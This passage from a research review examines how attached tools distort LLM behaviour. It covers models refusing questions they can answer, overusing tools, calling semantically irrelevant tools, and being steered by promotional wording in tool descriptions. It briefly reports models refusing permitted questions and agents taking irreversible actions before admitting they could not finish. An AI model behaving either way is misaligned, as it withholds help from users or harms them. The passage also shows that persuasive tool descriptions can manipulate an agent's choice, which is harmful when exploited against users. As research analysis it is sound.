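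The evidence from different subjects is weaker than it first appears. Paturi and colleagues observe that models lost the most answers where the tool's function was closest to the question, as with definite and indefinite integrals. The median model answered only 37% of the calculus questions, compared with 90% of those on politics and civics. However, the highest median, 91%, was for measurement questions, such as "How many metres are in one kilometre?", asked beside a unit converter. That question seems about as close to the tool's function as possible. The converter could also answer it, despite the researchers' rule that calling the tool must not produce the answer, so a call may have done no harm in this subject. The experiment had no condition with a completely unrelated tool, which would have been a better test of whether closeness matters.

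The refusals may instead come from training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports refusal phrases, such as "my current capabilities are limited to the tools listed", in about 780 sampled examples from Nemotron, a public source of training data. A small model trained on this data generalized this to refusing any request that looked like a computation. Its score on irrelevance tests also rose, because it had become less likely to call tools in general.

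This account is compatible with the first. Training may teach a model to treat its tools as limits, or it may teach only a stock reply that involves no inference about the model's role. Either way, the effect matters for irrelevance tests, because a model usually earns credit on them for not calling the tool, whether it then answers the question or refuses. Flash-Lite avoided the unneeded tool in 92.2% of trials, so it would have scored very well.

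### Telling the model that tools are optional

To test their explanation, Paturi and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with an added instruction in the system prompt. The instruction described tools as optional sources of narrow information whose presence does not limit the model's general knowledge or the questions it may answer. It told the model to use a tool only when a question specifically requires it and, if the tool is unsuitable, to answer directly instead of refusing or forcing the question into the tool's format.

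The table gives percentages before and after the researchers added this instruction:

| Model | General questions correct | Tool questions correct | Tool questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 78.8 → 95.8 | 85.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 95.4 → 86.8 | 98.2 → 98.6 |
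| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 84.6 → 79.8 | 94.4 → 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 99.6 → 89.8 |

Adding the instruction raised correct answers to general questions from 63.5% to 88.0% across all six models, recovering about seven-tenths of the loss. This confirms that the models still had the knowledge. It also counts against the idea that a tool definition does harm merely by adding text to the prompt, because the instruction adds even more text.

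It is weaker evidence that the models had misunderstood their role. Only part of the instruction addresses that misunderstanding. The final part is an order not to refuse, which might work whatever the reason for refusing. Testing the parts separately would show whether a statement about what tools imply is enough to stop the refusals.

The instruction mainly hurt models that had little need for it. GPT-OSS gained 0.6 points on general questions, but it called the tool on only 72.4% of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered fewer tool questions correctly, though it called the tool as often as before, so the instruction must have affected something other than the decision to call. Llama and Flash-Lite improved on both kinds of question. A developer would therefore benefit from testing the instruction on their chosen model before adopting it.

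The scores for tool questions are also less reliable than those for general questions. The judge received the question and the final response, which is enough to check the name of a capital city but not the current weather in Paris.

### Calls that the model does not need

Llama's frequent calls show the opposite error, where a model calls a tool for something it could do alone. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place that no model could know about. Every task came with a suitable tool. With no instruction about when to use it, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864.

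Unlike the tools in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, these tools could supply the answer, so an unneeded call mostly wasted time and money. Sun and colleagues then tried to discourage such calls through the prompt. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. When the prompt described the tools as expensive and asked models to use them sparingly, the models made fewer calls but also skipped some that they needed. For each call it avoided, Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy on hard tasks as on easy ones.

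Something similar happened to GPT-OSS after the added instruction. A general warning against tools can affect necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, so its wording has to do more than make the model reluctant to use tools.

Unneeded tool calls can also make answers less accurate. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems, first without tools and then with a tool for running Python code. They classed a problem as simple for a given model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the tool. On simple problems, access to the tool lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0%, Gemini 3's from 98.0% to 86.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 88.6% to 39.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.8%.

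GPT-5.2 averaged only one call for every ten simple problems. If calls caused its entire loss in accuracy, then in more than two-fifths of the attempts that included a call, the model must have got a problem wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Otherwise, having the tool did some harm even without a call, as it did with Flash-Lite.

Part of the fall may come from how the researchers sorted the problems, because they appear to have used the same eight attempts for sorting and for calculating the score without tools. Some problems would then count as simple because of lucky attempts, and scores on them would tend to fall on any second try. That seems unlikely to explain drops as large as those of Gemini 3 or Llama 3.2. The same effect would exaggerate the benefit of tools on hard problems, though Gemini 3's gain there, from 11.9% to 62.9%, is much too large to come from this alone.

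### Why models overuse tools

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that models misjudge what they can do unaided. To measure how reliably each model could solve each problem, they had it make 1,024 attempts without tools. They expected fewer tool calls on problems that a model almost always got right, but found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where it succeeded more than 90% of the time without tools.

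The second proposed cause is training that rewards a correct final answer and ignores how the model reached it. Zeng and colleagues express the choice as a comparison, in which calling a tool is worthwhile if:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct from memory) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If R and λ are both 1 and a call costs 0.05, the call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. If training ignores cost, λ is zero and even the slightest improvement justifies a call.

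The training results support this second cause. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded only for correct answers, its average tool use rose during training from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds per problem. When Zeng and colleagues continued training with a small penalty for each call, the model averaged 1.7 rounds across three sets of test problems, compared with 5.1 under the original reward. Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The experiments covered only mathematics and Python, so they do not show how much a similar penalty would help with search engines or other tools.

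The evidence that models misjudge their own knowledge is less settled. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of correct solutions, teaching them to prefer the one with fewer tool calls. This cut tool use by 22.7% in one model and 82.8% in another, and accuracy improved slightly. They took this as confirmation that the models had learned the limits of their own knowledge. But the training might only have taught the models to call tools less often, without improving their judgement of what they know.

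Sun and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reply, and trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. It remained fairly accurate among tasks of the same difficulty, so it was not relying only on obvious signs such as enormous numbers or invented names. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about whether they needed a tool, but they made tool calls that did not reflect it.

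Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, using a stricter standard of need. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a particular model only if the model answered the question correctly in all ten attempts without one. By this measure, four small models made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Most of these errors arose because the model's action did not match its internal signal of whether it needed a tool. That signal was harder to detect for factual questions, so the conclusion is firmer for arithmetic.

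Cheng and colleagues also found that whether models overused or underused tools depended on the task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unneeded calls on 38.2% of problems and missed needed ones on 3.5%. On factual questions, those rates were 13.2% and 17.9%. A developer who saw only the arithmetic results might discourage tool use and make the model's factual answers worse.

If the fault lies between the signal and the action, it may be possible to correct it there. Sun and colleagues used their classifier to start the model's reply with a short sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Nobody has yet reported whether a similar signal is present when a model like Flash-Lite refuses a question it can answer. If it is, the same method might help with refusals.

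### Newer models and the effect of the prompt

All six models that Paturi and colleagues tested date from 2024 or 2025. The closest evidence on several later models comes from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), which tested 19 models on 250 questions that needed no tool, such as a request to explain a common investment strategy. Each question came with nine tools from the relevant profession. Seventeen of the models, including Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, called a tool on at most 1.6% of these questions and answered more than 95% correctly.

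The system prompt in Soni's experiment describes the kinds of question the model should answer from its own knowledge and warns that calling a tool for them wastes the user's time. It also gives the model a definite role, such as financial research analyst. The results therefore resemble those that Paturi and colleagues obtained with their added instruction. They show that newer models can answer general questions when they have tools available and the prompt makes answering such questions part of their role. Soni did not run the same questions without that guidance, or without the tools, so the effect of tools without guidance on these models remains unmeasured.

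Two models called tools despite the guidance, Llama 3.1 70B on 77.7% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 98.4%. Soni attributes this to the model family and its training, since Qwen2.5 72B, which is similar in size to Llama 3.1 70B, made no unneeded calls.

The way the software presents tools to Llama may be another cause. *Improve chat template for function calling* shows a template, the text wrapped around messages to the model, that adds an instruction to reply with a function call whenever tools are attached. Meta's *Llama 3.3* includes an example prompt telling the model that it will need to make one or more calls, and to point out if none of the functions can be used. A model that follows such a prompt closely would call tools too often, or report that no tool fits when it could have answered.

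Two experiments with the same model suggest that the way a tool is presented affects whether the model calls it. Cheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a calculator in a format suited to the model, and it called the calculator on fewer than one in five arithmetic problems. It failed to make a needed call far more often than it made an unneeded one. The two experiments used different questions as well as different prompts, so they cannot establish how much of the difference comes from the template. Still, the results make it unlikely that Llama 3.1 calls available tools indiscriminately.

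## A tool that fits the words but not the goal

The models in those experiments could have answered without a tool. An agent faces a different problem when a request needs a tool and none of the available ones can do the job. Researchers have tested for several years whether models decline in such cases, but many of their tests used tools so unrelated to the request that recent models hardly ever call them.

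### How benchmarks test refusal

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that contains the best-known tests. The benchmark combines expert-curated and user-contributed tools and requests, and it includes irrelevance tests. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to the current version, lists 240 curated irrelevance items and 884 "live" ones from users. The overall irrelevance score averages the two parts equally, according to *TOUMAII* (2026), so each curated item counts nearly four times as much as a live one.

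These tests give credit for not calling a tool, so a model also passes when the scoring software cannot read its call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored 100% because the software couldn't read any of its answers as calls, although some were calls in the wrong format. With a more lenient parser, the score fell to 87.5%.

*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar, older test. The researchers started with requests that each had one correct tool, removed that tool and the ones most similar to it, and drew a random list from the rest. The right choice was therefore "none". ChatGPT made it on 50.35% of requests, and seven other models of the time did so on less than 7%. These scores are now out of date. Removing the similar tools made sense, because one of them might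 have served the request, but it left only obvious mismatches.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) used tools that came closer to fitting the request, and also recorded what a model did instead of calling one. Each of its 3,652 items has four possible responses: call a tool, ask for a missing detail, admit that the tools cannot help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because the questions need something like live information or a database. To write questions that a tool could not answer, the researchers gave a language model the tool's definition and asked for a related question outside its scope. In one example, the tool retrieves student records and the user wants the students' grades.

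Models can rank differently on the two kinds of test. GPT-4o declined 83.8% of BFCL's irrelevance items but chose the right response on only 61.3% of a *When2Call* sample, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.6% and 64.3% on the same tests. Some open models avoided the unsuitable tool but then made up an answer or asked a pointless question, and hardly ever responded that they could not help. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

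More recent results are mixed. *TOUMAII* reports that Granite 4.1 3B, a small model from IBM, scores 76.0% on BFCL's irrelevance tests. The broadest evidence on large models comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a contradictory instruction or a missing tool. A model gets credit only if it acts on one task and explicitly declines or asks a question on the other. Choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%.

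Insufficient tools are only one of the eight reasons for holding back in *AgentAbstain*, so these totals do not show how often a current model calls a tool that cannot do the job. They do suggest that large models still have trouble recognizing when to stop. Some agents took an irreversible action before telling the user that they could not complete the task.

### The wrong console

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, argue that random pairing hides a specific weakness. Suppose a user asks whether "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the agent's only tool checks for sales on Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't answer the question, yet the request supplies values for both of its parameters, game_title and region.

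Liu and colleagues call this structural alignment. Let A be the set of details in the request and P the set of the tool's parameters:

A = {"Spider-Man: Miles Morales", "Canadian"}

P = {game_title, region}

A tool is structurally aligned with a request if each detail in the request is a valid value for exactly one of the tool's parameters, and each parameter gets exactly one detail. Separately, a tool is semantically irrelevant if its function does not help achieve the user's goal. The Switch tool is both structurally aligned and semantically irrelevant.

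The word "PlayStation" does not appear in A, and Liu and colleagues treat it as part of the goal. A reader might reasonably count it as a third detail, in which case the match would no longer be one-to-one. Their definition therefore depends on first deciding which words state the goal and which fill in the details. They decided this when they built the test items, so it causes no confusion within the experiment, but the definition would be harder to apply to requests from real users.

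To build their dataset, SABEval, they turned tools from BFCL and another benchmark, ACEBench, into 101 templates. A tool that looks up a basketball player by name, for example, became a template for looking up any kind of athlete. They filled in each template with different categories, such as basketball, baseball and cricket, to produce sibling tools with the same parameters but different functions. GPT-4o wrote at least five requests for each tool. Every request had to name the category, give a value for every parameter and make sense without clarification. For each of ten pairs of siblings per template, the researchers then matched five requests meant for one sibling with the other. Any tool call on the resulting 5,050 items (101 × 10 × 5) counts as an error.

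The dataset also has four harder versions, which add between one and four parameters to every template. GPT-4o wrote new requests that supplied the extra values.

Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, along with two models that other developers had adapted from Llama 3.1 8B for tool use. They recorded whether the marker that opens a tool call was the model's most likely first output. The table gives the percentage of requests on which it was:

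| Model | Randomly paired tool | Aligned tool | Aligned tool with four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.04 | 89.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.26 | 83.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.86 | 90.44 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.67 | 71.47 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.51 | 39.98 |

An agent in use is more likely to have a tool that nearly fits the request than one picked at random. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a refund on a transaction when the agent has only a tool for transferring funds. A wrong call could cost the user money. A developer who relied on tests that pair requests with random tools would conclude that these models almost never call an irrelevant tool.

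Some errors in SABEval are more forgivable. The sibling categories for athletes include soccer and futsal, a form of indoor soccer, and searching a soccer database for a futsal player by name is not absurd. The test counts that search as an error, just as it would a transfer of funds.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The jump from 0.16% to about 40% does not by itself prove that matching parameters caused it. A randomly chosen tool usually differs from the request in both subject and parameters, so a model could reject it for either reason. The Switch tool shares the request's subject, video games, which could also explain some of the jump.

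Liu and colleagues therefore kept the request and the tool's function the same and changed one parameter. In the first kind of change, they substituted a parameter, for example replacing region with a setting for whether to include downloadable extras. "Canadian" then has nowhere to go, and the new parameter has no value. In the second, they removed region and left only game_title. In the third, they kept both parameters and added the setting for extras, which the user had not mentioned. They started from the version of SABEval with one extra parameter per tool. Wrong calls by the Qwen3 models, in percent, fell in every case:

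| Model | Original tool | Parameter added | Parameter removed | Parameter substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.44 | 52.85 | 33.80 | 32.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.43 | 46.20 | 26.08 | 23.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.40 | 50.24 | 35.27 | 29.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.22 | 55.41 | 41.52 | 34.47 |

This is good evidence of causation, because the user's goal did not change. For Watt-Tool, substituting a parameter cut wrong calls by 83%. An extra parameter led to more wrong calls when the request supplied its value and fewer when it did not, so a simple preference for tools with many parameters cannot explain the results.

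Matching parameters do not explain all of the wrong calls. After a substitution, the Qwen3 models still called the wrong tool on 23% to 34% of requests, far more often than with random tools. The altered tools still matched some of the user's details and dealt with a similar subject. Liu and colleagues did not test a tool with a similar subject and no matching parameters, so their results cannot show how much each contributes.

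Another possible explanation for the wrong calls is that an aligned tool shares more wording with the request. To test this, the researchers moved details out of the parameters and into the tool's description. In one example, a user wants hiking shoes for a man with overpronation, a foot that rolls too far inwards, but the tool recommends sandals. The altered description mentions male sandals, and the tool keeps its parameter for the foot condition but loses the one for gender. These changes make the tool's text more similar to the request but leave the model fewer parameters to fill in. If shared wording alone explained the wrong calls, their rate should have risen. With four details moved, it fell from 90.44% to 70.99% for Qwen3-14B and from 83.05% to 57.07% for Qwen3-8B.

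The same result helps address a doubt about the harder versions of SABEval, whose longer requests could make the one word that rules the tool out easier to miss. In this test, the requests stayed the same length, and the number of parameters to fill still made a difference.

### Two pathways inside the model

To learn how these decisions arise, Liu and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each link between two positions has a weight that determines how much information passes. The researchers estimated how much each link pushes the model towards calling the tool. They began with a score for the decision:

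m = log P(tool call) − log P(most likely refusal)

The first term comes from the probability that the model's output begins with the tool-call marker. The second comes from the most likely opening word of a refusal, such as "I" or "The". A positive m means that the model favours the call. The exact effect of a link with weight α is the change in m when the weight becomes zero. Testing millions of links separately would take too long, so they used an approximation:

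effect of the link ≈ α × ∂m/∂α

The derivative ∂m/∂α is the rate at which the score changes with the weight. The model can compute it for all links at once.

Many of these links would affect any tool call, so the researchers compared requests on which the model wrongly called the tool with versions in which a substituted parameter made it decline. The links that mattered much more in the first case form the structural pathway, which matches details to parameters. The researchers also compared requests on which the model declined the wrong tool with the same requests beside the right tool, which the model called. The links identified by this comparison form the semantic pathway, which checks whether the tool suits the goal and makes the call less likely if it doesn't. In Qwen3-8B, each pathway consists of 23 links between broad parts of the prompt, such as the tool definition and the request.

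When a model wrongly called a tool, its structural pathway was stronger and its semantic pathway weaker than when it declined. In the Qwen3 models, the structural pathway drew heavily on the instruction about how to format a tool call, as if being able to fill in the call were a reason to make it. The two models adapted from Llama did not show this pattern, so it may come from Qwen's prompt or training.

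To test whether the pathways influence decisions or merely correlate with them, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights in the semantic pathway by between 1.1 and 1.5 and those in the structural pathway by between 0.5 and 0.9, choosing the exact values on a separate set of items. On tools they had not used to find the pathways, the average rate of wrong calls across all five models and all versions of SABEval fell from 56.3% to 10.7%. Scores on ACEBench, which tests whether models can use suitable tools, changed by at most four points.

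The researchers tried simpler remedies too. The results for Qwen3-8B show the percentage of wrong calls:

| Remedy | Original SABEval | With four more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.39 | 82.44 |
| Telling the model to point out when no tool can be used | 19.90 | 66.20 |
| One complete example of a correct refusal | 63.71 | 96.98 |
| The same kind of example, summarised in words | 30.54 | 79.95 |
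| Adjusting the pathways | 4.29 | 11.12 |
| Further training on such items | 1.41 | 4.39 |

The complete example of a refusal more than doubled the errors on the original items. Liu and colleagues suspect that seeing another full tool definition makes the model attend even more to structure. They used only one randomly chosen example, though, and another might have worked better. The sentence about pointing out unsuitable tools made almost no difference to ToolACE and Watt-Tool. Their standard prompt already contains nearly the same sentence, so the result mainly shows that repeating it does not help.

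Further training gave the lowest error rates, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the trained model also began to reject suitable tools. That is a risk, since when Ross and colleagues trained a small model to decline or ask, its accuracy on BFCL requests that did need a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training it instead to prefer the right response over a specific wrong one kept more of that accuracy.

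Letting the model reason before it responds only partly solved the problem. On a sample of 250 requests, Qwen3's reasoning mode cut wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% in the 8B model and from 50.8% to 29.2% in the 14B model. Larger models were no more reliable. Of the four sizes in the parameter experiment, Qwen3-32B had the highest rate of wrong calls and Qwen3-8B the lowest. These are all fairly small open models, and nobody has reported SABEval results for the largest commercial ones.

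### Does the model misread the request?

A model might wrongly call the Switch tool for several reasons. It might interpret the request as being about Switch games, or about games in general. It might correctly interpret the request as being about PlayStation but treat the tool as covering PlayStation too. Or it might interpret both the request and the tool correctly and call the tool anyway. The tool has changed the model's reading of the request only in the first case. Liu and colleagues measured the start of a call, which looks the same in all three cases.

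Misreading seems the least likely of these, because every request names the category and has only one sensible meaning. The same models can also state the difference when they decline, as when a Qwen3 model explains that its function compares VR headsets but the user asked about drones. However, a model that notices the difference in one request may miss it in another, so the refusals don't show why the models made the wrong calls.

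The pathway experiment suggests that the model often had the information it needed to decline, because the researchers could reduce wrong calls by changing the weight on existing links, without adding new information. This could mean that the model does check the tool against the goal, but the match between the request's details and the tool's parameters outweighs that check. It could also mean that the check is so weak that the mismatch has little effect until researchers strengthen the check.

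Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mismatch more directly in *T-Lens*. In one example, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had to find the area of a triangle when its only tool calculated body-mass index. It called the tool and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. To detect such cases, the researchers used a technique that links words to directions in a model's internal activity. They built a direction from words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" and their opposites, then separated the part of it that reflects uncertainty from the part that reflects whether the tool applies.

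In four models, replacing a suitable tool with an unsuitable one strengthened an internal signal that the tool did not apply, while renaming or rewording a suitable tool did not. A filter that combined this signal with two measures of uncertainty stopped 52% of inappropriate calls on BFCL when the researchers set it to block 5% of necessary ones. A filter based only on the model's uncertainty about its output stopped 35%. On two other benchmarks, output uncertainty alone caught 15.0% and 6.9% of inappropriate calls. The models apparently had little uncertainty about their output in most of those calls, even when their internal activity carried some sign of the mismatch.

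This supports the idea that models sometimes register that a tool is unsuitable and call it anyway, much as Sun and colleagues found for tools that a model does not need. However, the filter missed nearly half of the inappropriate calls on BFCL and more than four-fifths on MetaTool. The signal may also be less specific than its name suggests, and could be a general indication that something is wrong. Filters built from unrelated opposites such as "happy" and "unhappy" stopped 53.8% of inappropriate calls on average, compared with 56.4% for the original filter under the same conditions. Malagnino and colleagues note that they have yet to test whether the model acts on the signal, which would require strengthening or weakening it and watching what the model does.

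Another way to find out whether a model has detected a mismatch between the tool and the request is to ask it. On MetaTool, a filter that prompted each model to judge whether its proposed call was correct stopped 34.7% of inappropriate calls, about twice as many as the internal signal did. In those cases, the model could identify the error when asked. But the question also gives the model a second chance to compare the tool with the request, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it had detected the mismatch before proposing the call.

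The evidence suggests that at least some of the wrong calls happen because the model fails to act on the mismatch, rather than because it misreads the goal. A researcher could get better evidence by letting the Switch tool return a 30% discount and reading the model's reply. If the model reports the discount and warns that it applies only to the Switch, it must have kept track of the user's goal. If it announces a discount on the PlayStation Store, it has either misread the request or lost track of what the tool does. Asking the model which console the user named, and then which console the tool covers, would help to separate these two explanations.

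Measuring the model's internal activity could avoid prompting it to take a second look at the request. Researchers could train a classifier to detect from this activity which console the user means, using requests with no tool attached, and then add the Switch tool. If the classifier's output shifts from PlayStation to Switch just before a wrong call, the tool has changed the model's reading. If it stays on PlayStation, the error arises later. The timing of the measurement matters because a model may settle on a call early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies signals near the start of a model's output that track whether it will call a tool, including on *When2Call* and BFCL's irrelevance tests. If such a signal appears before the model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may not accurately explain why it made the call.

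Even those experiments would use requests that state the goal clearly, and SABEval excludes ambiguous ones by design. A researcher could test for steering by asking "Is Spider-Man on sale in Canada?", which names no console, and comparing the results with a Switch tool, a PlayStation tool and no tool. The models often called a Switch tool for a question that named PlayStation, so they would probably call it at least as often when the user names no console. Calling it then would be reasonable only if someone had chosen the tool for Switch owners.

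## When several tools fit: the effect of names, descriptions and order

An agent often has more than one tool that could serve a request. If a user connects two email servers, for instance, the agent has two ways to send the same message. Researchers have tested how models choose between such tools and found that the wording of a tool's description and the tool's position in the list strongly affect the choice.

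These experiments measure which tool an agent chooses, not how it interprets the request. A request for tomorrow's weather in Paris means the same thing whichever of two equivalent weather services the agent calls. The same preferences among tools could change the agent's interpretation when each tool fits a different reading of the request, as a delete tool and a sorting tool do for the report folder.

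### Two identical tools with different descriptions

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested the effect of wording alone. They took BFCL cases in which a request comes with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that did the same thing and had an identical interface but an edited description.

Models tend to favour tools near the top of a list, so the researchers made two versions of each case, one with the edited tool before the original and one with it after. A model that always called the first tool would then use both equally often and show no preference for the edit. For each tool, they calculated a correct usage rate, the share of cases in which the model called that tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. A case could count towards both tools' rates if the model called both.

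Some edits to a tool's description added assertive phrasing, a claim that the tool is actively maintained, a usage example, the name of a well-known company, or numbers. Others changed the description's length, tone or language. Faghih and colleagues found that assertive phrasing led GPT-4.1 to choose the edited tool up to seven times as often as the original. The most effective edits raised this ratio above ten for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. If a model called one tool per request, a ratio of ten would leave the original with about 9% of the calls.

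The researchers then compared the strongest edits across 17 models. Assertive phrasing and combinations of several edits worked best overall, and claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models that reason before answering were also susceptible. This round tested the edited descriptions against each other instead of against the original, so the results rank the edits but do not show that all 17 models have a tenfold preference.

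Some of this behaviour may be sensible, since an active maintainer is a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical tools. But the model can't check whether the claim is true, and it may give empty praise as much weight. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared empty praise with checkable specifications in an experiment on GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it only about as much as a single superlative like "world-class".

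### Measuring a preference among real services

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied real services from an online marketplace. They formed ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text, and generated 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer. They gave each model each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

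To measure bias, they compared the model's choices with an even spread:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of services in the group and Pᵢ is the share of runs in which the model chose service i. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the spread even. If a model chose one of five services 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, δ would be ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the same measure for positions in the list and averaged the two:

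| Model | Service bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

These averages look low for the amount of bias they represent. A model that always chose the same service would score 0.8 for services and, because of the rotation, 0 for positions, while one that always chose the first tool would score the reverse. Either would average 0.4, only slightly more than DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini.

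Within a group, a model was usually biased towards either particular services or particular positions, and it relied more on position when no service stood out. The newer and larger models in the table, which come from five companies, tended to favour the same services, so their preferences probably have a common source.

Spreading calls evenly across services is a standard of fairness to the companies that sell them. A user may be happy with an agent that always calls the same service, provided that service is reliable. The results matter for how models interpret requests because they show how much of a model's choice can depend on things the user never mentioned.

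### What the models respond to

Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether seven features of each service could explain these preferences, including the length of its description, its number of parameters and any promotional wording. The best predictor was how similar in meaning the description was to the request, but a linear model using all seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often a model chose each service. The analysis covered only 50 services, and a correlation cannot show that similarity caused the choice.

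The researchers therefore changed the tool definitions directly, using Gemini and GPT-3.5. They scrambled names, descriptions or parameter descriptions by replacing them with random text, then measured how far the choices shifted on the same scale from 0 to 1. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. For Gemini, scrambling both tool and parameter descriptions shifted the choices by 0.450, and scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group shifted them by 0.419. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest effect.

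Avoiding a tool with an unreadable description is reasonable, so these results mainly show that models use descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services in a group tested the effect of wording better, because both descriptions stayed readable. The swap moved 33.8% of Gemini's choices. However, the effect varied widely between groups, and in some the same kind of change made hardly any difference.

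Familiarity from training can also affect which tool an agent chooses. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B continued pretraining (further training to predict text) on about 3.5 million tokens filled with details of one language-identification service. Before this, the model had chosen the service for 0.6% of the relevant requests. That share rose to 12.2% after a third of the training and 12.8% by the end, still below the 20% of an equal share. The experiment covered only one service and a small model, but it suggests that an agent may favour a provider simply because its training data mentioned that provider often.

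### Near-duplicates with different parameters

Many tools offered through MCP are near-duplicates. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined records of 367,174 MCP tools in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* Among those for sending email, 169 were named send_email, and these used 78 different sets of parameters. One might call the recipient "to" and another "recipient_id".

To find out whether such details affect the choice, Li and colleagues gave five models from 2026 sets of tools for the same task that differed in one respect at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. They separated the effect of each change from the effect of list order with this formula:

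P(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

The value of xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the variant under test and 0 if it doesn't. β measures the variant's effect on the model's choice, and γᵢ measures the effect of the tool's position. Each unit of β or γᵢ multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. When GPT-5.4 mini chose among three email tools, the more common parameter name had a β of 4.13, which multiplies the odds by about 62. A fuller description had a β of 1.37, which multiplies them by about 4.

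Parameters had the largest and most consistent effects across the five models. Given two email tools, the models chose one that used "recipient_id" in place of "to" only 1% to 10% of the time. They chose one that used "receiver" 35% to 51% of the time, although that word never appeared in the requests. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a request for an identifier instead of an email address. When both tools explained their fields in the same words, the disadvantage disappeared. The models seem to have been judging, reasonably, whether the tool could use what the user had supplied.

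This need not contradict *BiasBusters*, where parameters mattered least, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameters' descriptions but not their names. Those unchanged names may also help explain why models still had favourites after the researchers scrambled nearly everything else.

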